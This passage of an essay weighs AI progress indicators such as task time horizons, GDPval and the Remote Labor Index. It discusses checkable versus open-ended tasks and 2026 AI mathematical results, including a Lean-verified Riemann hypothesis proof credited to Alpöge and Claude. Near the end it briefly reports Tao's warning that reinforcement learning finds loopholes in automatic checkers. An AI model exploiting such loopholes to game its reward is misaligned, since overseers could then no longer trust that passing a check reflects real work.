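| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is less than a seventh of the 16 hours that the best models had reached on METR's tasks in May. Part of the difference comes from how people measured task length. METR's testers were new to each task, whereas researchers at OpenAI know their own code, and a job that takes an insider two hours may take a newcomer a whole day. The rest probably comes from the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for running finished models, so length alone is a poor guide to a task's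 difficulty.

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original graph. But the 80% horizon barely grew. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He argues that the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month.

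The calculation in the table can't support such a strong conclusion, because it uses two points to estimate success on tasks much shorter than either and is therefore very sensitive to small changes in them. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 36 minutes and would have grown about as fast as the 50% one. There is also reason to expect slow growth even if agents improve quickly, because when researchers see an agent handle easy jobs well, they start giving it harder ones of the same length. Naam's case would be much stronger if OpenAI had kept a fixed set of real tasks and tried each new model on it.

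#### What counts as success

Two tests from autumn 2025 show how much the result depends on the standard. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to supply tasks from their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 paid freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. Evaluators asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

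Both figures describe AI systems that companies have since replaced several times, but the gap between them is still informative. The GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the result was usually a document. The freelance projects were often longer, and one corrupt file or missing scene could make the whole project worthless. A reader in 2025 might have concluded from the first result alone that AI was about to match professionals, or from the second alone that it was nearly useless for paid work.

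#### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The largest gap is on tasks where even experts disagree about what success looks like. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Newer models did better, though. Designs from models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those from models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Since the staff found none of the designs useful, the bar must be lower than what they would actually use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

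Models are better at tasks that a program can check, largely because the program can reward them for those tasks during training. Automatic checking also makes a task easy to put in a benchmark. The indicators therefore contain too many of the tasks that models practise most, and will tend to overstate how good models are at everything else.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising, and welcomed METR's attempt to measure them. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had pointed out the same gap earlier in November. The gap is a problem for the argument from trends, which assumes that the abilities AGI requires improve along with those that tests measure.

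An advocate can reply that models are behind on open-ended work but improving, and that they would not have gone from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year if training on checkable tasks were useless for it. That is reasonable, but two verbal grades are not enough to establish a rate of improvement. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The sceptics' claim that the gap is growing has the same problem, because it depends on measuring progress on both checkable and open-ended work.

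### Distance to AGI or progress from a starting point

To measure how far away AGI is, an indicator needs a level that represents AGI, and equal steps along its scale must take roughly equal amounts of work. The AGI score has such a level, but its steps probably take unequal amounts of work, since long-term storage may need far more research than the other missing points. Epoch's index and perplexity have no level that represents AGI.

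The time horizon has no agreed endpoint either, though people often propose one, such as tasks that take a month or a year. The choice of endpoint matters less than one might expect. The table extends two trends. It starts METR's at 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles it every four months. It starts the trend implied by OpenAI's own work at 2.2 hours in October and doubles it every five months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

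| Length of task that AGI requires | METR's tasks | OpenAI's own work |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| One working year | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| A 40-year career | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 |

A career is 480 times as long as a month, but an exponential trend would go from month-long tasks to career-long ones in only three or four years. Moving from METR's tasks to real work adds another two or three years. Both sides in the debate could accept differences of this size. The dates shift by decades only if growth slows down or if the missing ability is unrelated to task length.

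Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written in 2025 about METR's first graph, objected to this kind of reading, arguing that the study offered little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. Benson-Tilsen's position goes further. If a model can't form its own concepts, it could still complete a hundred-hour task that needs no new concept, but it might not be able to reach an insight that takes a mathematician half an hour. No point on either axis of METR's graph would then represent AGI.

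METR's test-design task comes closer to measuring the distance to AGI, even though it produces only a verbal grade. The people who would use the designs judge them, so "useful" is a real endpoint, and the models have not reached it. But it covers only one small part of one job. Measuring that distance would require judgements like this across most kinds of intellectual work, on tasks that developers had not seen, repeated often enough to show a rate.

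## What do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show?

In their 2025 exchange, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demski both took poor work on unfamiliar problems as a sign that LLMs might lack something important. Demski gave the examples of LLMs wrongly answering unusual questions about category theory and making errors in proofs of new theorems. Newer versions still made errors in such proofs, and the only change Demski found was that the errors were harder to spot.

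Demski compared the models to students who have memorised every textbook without doing any exercises. Demski had not tried the category theory questions on a model that reasons at length, and was a little pessimistic about how it would do. If LLMs could handle only cases close to ones they had seen, they should have kept failing at famous unsolved problems.

### What AI proved in 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI calls this the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM resolved.

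In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. The neuroscientist Zador explains in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in OpenAI's proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The proof has been written in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks that every step follows logically. People had been close to a similar result. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the breakdown of fluid equations the same day.

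On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes them as covering 372 families of problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so people did little to guide it once they had chosen the problems. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with code for a computer to check. People have to check the others, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because of a sign error.

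One manuscript was about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Repeating this on blocks within blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81. Later work brought it to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model proved that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. The proof uses a theory of Strassen's in which the exponent depends on a family of measurements, and shows that none of them is too large, without spelling out a method. On 24 November OpenAI added an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, although many researchers had expected the minimum to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* reports that the company formalised the exponent in Lean.

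The day before, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, answering a question from the late 1970s about what makes some calculations hard. A matrix with first row a, b and second row c, d has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. In larger matrices, too, the two have the same terms and differ only in their signs. A 20-by-20 determinant has 2.4 × 10^18 terms, but a computer can find it in a few thousand steps because the minus signs allow a shortcut. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. For an n-by-n matrix, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

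#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all its zeros should have a real part of exactly 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the hypothesis limits the error to roughly 10^12, apart from a slowly growing factor. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had already ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, but that still allows an error of about 10^21.

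Alpöge published only Lean code, 17 million lines of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, then checked the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results behind the theorems and found no errors. Two separately written kernels are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, so a software error probably doesn't explain why the proof passed.

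So Demski's two failures were not permanent. Hidden errors can't explain a proof that passes these checks, and the answer was not in any textbook. But a model could still have reached it by combining what was in the textbooks.

### Applying techniques and building theories

In the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Patel used the phrase "deductive overhang" for what people could infer from data they already have if they knew how to look. He later asked Tao, a leading mathematician, a similar question about mathematics: how much would we learn by applying every known technique to every open problem?

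Tao said that nobody had the data to answer fully. He said that in papers in the top journals, known methods usually handle about 80% of the problem, and the mathematician has to invent something for the rest. AI had become very good at trying the known methods, but he had not yet seen it get any further when they all failed. It also couldn't build on partial progress. He compared the models to robots that can jump two metres but can't reach a handhold, stay there and jump again. When people systematically tried AI on Paul Erdős's open problems, it solved 1% or 2% of them.

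Some months later, but still before the autumn results, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, drew a related distinction for Patel between three ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. It might connect two fields whose experts rarely talk to each other. It might build a "new mountain" of theory, as mathematicians did over centuries before Andrew Wiles could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Or it might just work harder and produce a thousand-page proof from which nobody learns much. Sanderson thought that only building new theories was clearly an ability that should spread to the rest of the economy.

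OpenAI's October release provides some of the data that Tao lacked. Its 9% success rate isn't directly comparable with his 1% or 2%, because it includes partial progress and OpenAI chose the problems. But it suggests that known techniques could still produce a great deal of progress, unless the model was also inventing new techniques.

### How the Riemann proof works

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If that polynomial has degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 roots, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If each solution is a root ten times over, as 3 is a root of (x − 3)² twice over, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

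This repetition is called multiplicity, and mathematicians test for it with derivatives. Both (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are zero when x is 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method does not carry over to primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, known transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition of the root.

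According to Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for primes. Claude then suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

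Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 in size can only be zero. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into steps:

1. The chains of lifts, together with other tools from number theory, give an upper limit for a weighted sum over primes. The limit holds throughout certain ranges, which can start as far out as one likes.
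2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum over that limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The relevant zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step.

#### Did it need a new kind of mathematics?

In March, Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. So far, the proof looks like a new connection. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both already existed, but using a very long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity was new.

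Zador tried to measure how many fields of mathematics the Riemann proof draws on. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Three of the other proofs were by humans, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, and Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician, so the result only roughly confirms that the proof connects many fields. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

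He also compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves. This comparison underrates the model. No computer could find a proof of this size by trying every sequence of inferences, so Claude and Alpöge needed some way to judge which steps were promising. That kind of judgment is a large part of what people admire in mathematicians, even when the result contains no new theory.

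It matters whether the Riemann proof needed originality. In the earlier numerical example of a "missing update", an impressive act raised the probability that a system was general from 10% to 50%. Learning for certain that the act had not required generality would lower the probability to 17%, while being only 80% sure of this would lower it to 33%. The same reasoning applies to originality, and mathematicians are still far from certain about what the proof required. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

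### Smaller inventions

Xie looked for new ideas in the October manuscripts. He selected 38 of the 372 families because their problems were prominent, and had an AI read each one, pick out up to three devices that made the proof work, and search for earlier uses of them. The AI graded each device as new, a new combination, an incremental change or unclear. Many were new combinations, and the proofs frequently used an established method in a new setting. None of the devices was a foundational theory comparable to the most important ones of the past century.

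But some devices did get the top grade. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One manuscript extends this result to fractions. Mathematicians had usually tried to do this by finding an equation that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but the manuscript's proof doesn't need one. If a program for fractions existed, it could be used in a procedure that alternates between two searches. The first tries whole numbers in the original equation, and the second runs tests that put longer and longer lists of questions to the program for fractions. If the equation has a whole-number solution, the first search finds it. If not, one of the tests must eventually fail. The procedure would therefore always reach the right answer for whole numbers, which is impossible, so the program for fractions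 can't exist.

This proof had no Lean version when Xie examined it, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had one. Roughly, the conjecture is that no fast program can distinguish certain puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from others in which almost none can. The proof uses a new way of encoding one puzzle in another. It adds random noise that rarely changes the result of a correct encoding but exposes many incorrect ones, so an existing theorem can be used to complete the proof.

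These examples come close to one of the tests that Adele Lopez proposed to Benson-Tilsen, in which an LLM solves a mathematical problem by introducing a useful new definition. They may also be closer to what Benson-Tilsen means by originality than a grand theory would be. A child who works out what a chair is has formed a small, useful concept, and even most professional mathematicians never found a branch of mathematics.

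The grades are provisional, though, because "new" means only that the AI found no precedent in the literature it searched. Xie also noticed cases of "rediscovery without citation", which are hard to interpret. Benson-Tilsen counts an idea as original if a person reinvents it independently. But a model may have reproduced the idea from its training data without citing the source, and the manuscript would look the same as if the model had reinvented it.

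Later use is a better sign of an idea's value than an AI's grade. Xie reports using a lemma from one manuscript to prove a new result about the size of logical circuits. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites at least five papers from October that build on OpenAI's partial result about the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof also built on earlier AI work. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline runs from a Stepanov-style argument that OpenAI published on 6 October to 16 November. In March, Tao had found that AI lacked this kind of cumulative progress. Six weeks of it led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although a person connected the stages.

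### Is mathematics a special case?

Lean checks proofs quickly and reliably, which makes mathematics ideal for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Few other fields have a comparable tool, so a sceptic may expect AI to achieve much less outside mathematics.

Tao gives early astronomy as an example of a field without such a judge. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, his theory predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. An automatic test of predictive accuracy would have rejected the better theory. The Sun-centred theory became more accurate than Ptolemy's only when Kepler replaced the circular orbits with ellipses.

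Mathematics has a similar example. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that fifth-degree equations have no general formula like the one for quadratic equations. Évariste Galois then studied how the symmetries of an equation's solutions determine whether such a formula exists, and started what became group theory. As Sanderson told Patel, Abel had already answered the famous question, so a checker that rewards solved problems would not have rewarded Galois's work. Human reviewers rejected it too. About 20 years passed before Joseph Liouville saw its value, and about 20 more before Camille Jordan turned it into something like modern group theory, which physicists later used to predict quarks.

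The first of advocates' two replies is that the tests need not cover everything. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI. Patel drew a similar conclusion from progress in mathematics.

The other reply is that people can make more parts of research testable. Sanderson wonders whether developers could reward a model for using fewer and simpler concepts, which might favour Galois's approach over a long calculation. Tao would like a partly formal language for assessing strategies and conjectures, the way Lean checks proofs, but calls this "more of a wish than a plan". He also warns that reinforcement learning is very good at finding loopholes in any such system.

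#### Shortening the proof and explaining it

Events after 20 November allow a small test of the objection, because people used AI both to shorten the Riemann proof and to explain it. The length of a proof is easy to measure, and Lean can confirm that a shorter version is still valid. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days. Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same five theorems.

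Explanation has gone more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of the central arithmetic bound. Root.cz describes two AI-assisted reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but human readers had not independently reviewed either one in full.

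The contrast fits the sceptic's objection, but two weeks is very little time to understand a proof of this size. Sanderson used to expect that people would still have to explain AI's proofs, but now thinks AI will probably be better at that too. If mathematicians have a clear, short account of the proof within a few months, mostly written by AI, the objection will look weaker.

### Which sceptical arguments survive?

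In mathematics, it is no longer tenable to claim that LLMs fail whenever a problem departs from the textbook, or that they can only repeat results people already have. The discoveries also count against Benson-Tilsen's narrower 2025 prediction that LLMs probably would not produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, but they do not refute it. Refuting it would require showing that the new devices are as good as people's and appear about as often, and Xie's survey is too small and provisional to show that.

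The results also make it harder to trust anyone's judgement about which problems require a missing idea. Tao knows as much as anyone about what makes a mathematical problem hard. Yet 35 days before the proof, by Mowshowitz's count, he said that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. Understanding AI reports that professional forecasters also thought such a result unlikely, giving a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven prize problems by the end of the year. Benson-Tilsen's belief that AGI requires several more ideas is the same kind of judgement. He could answer that Alpöge and Claude had an exact statement to prove and a program to check the proof, while nobody has either for general intelligence.

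The ability may still be narrow. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. AlphaGo was superhuman only at Go. Claude can do far more than one kind of task, so the comparison overstates its narrowness. However, models still do worse at open-ended work than at work a program can check.

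The discoveries also leave the objection about learning unanswered. As Tao told Patel in March, a model that solves a problem retains no memory of it in the next session and is no better at solving related ones. A person who had thought of replacing multiplicity with √X theta lifts would approach later problems differently, but the version of Claude that suggested it will start its next conversation without the idea unless someone adds the proof to its notes or training data.
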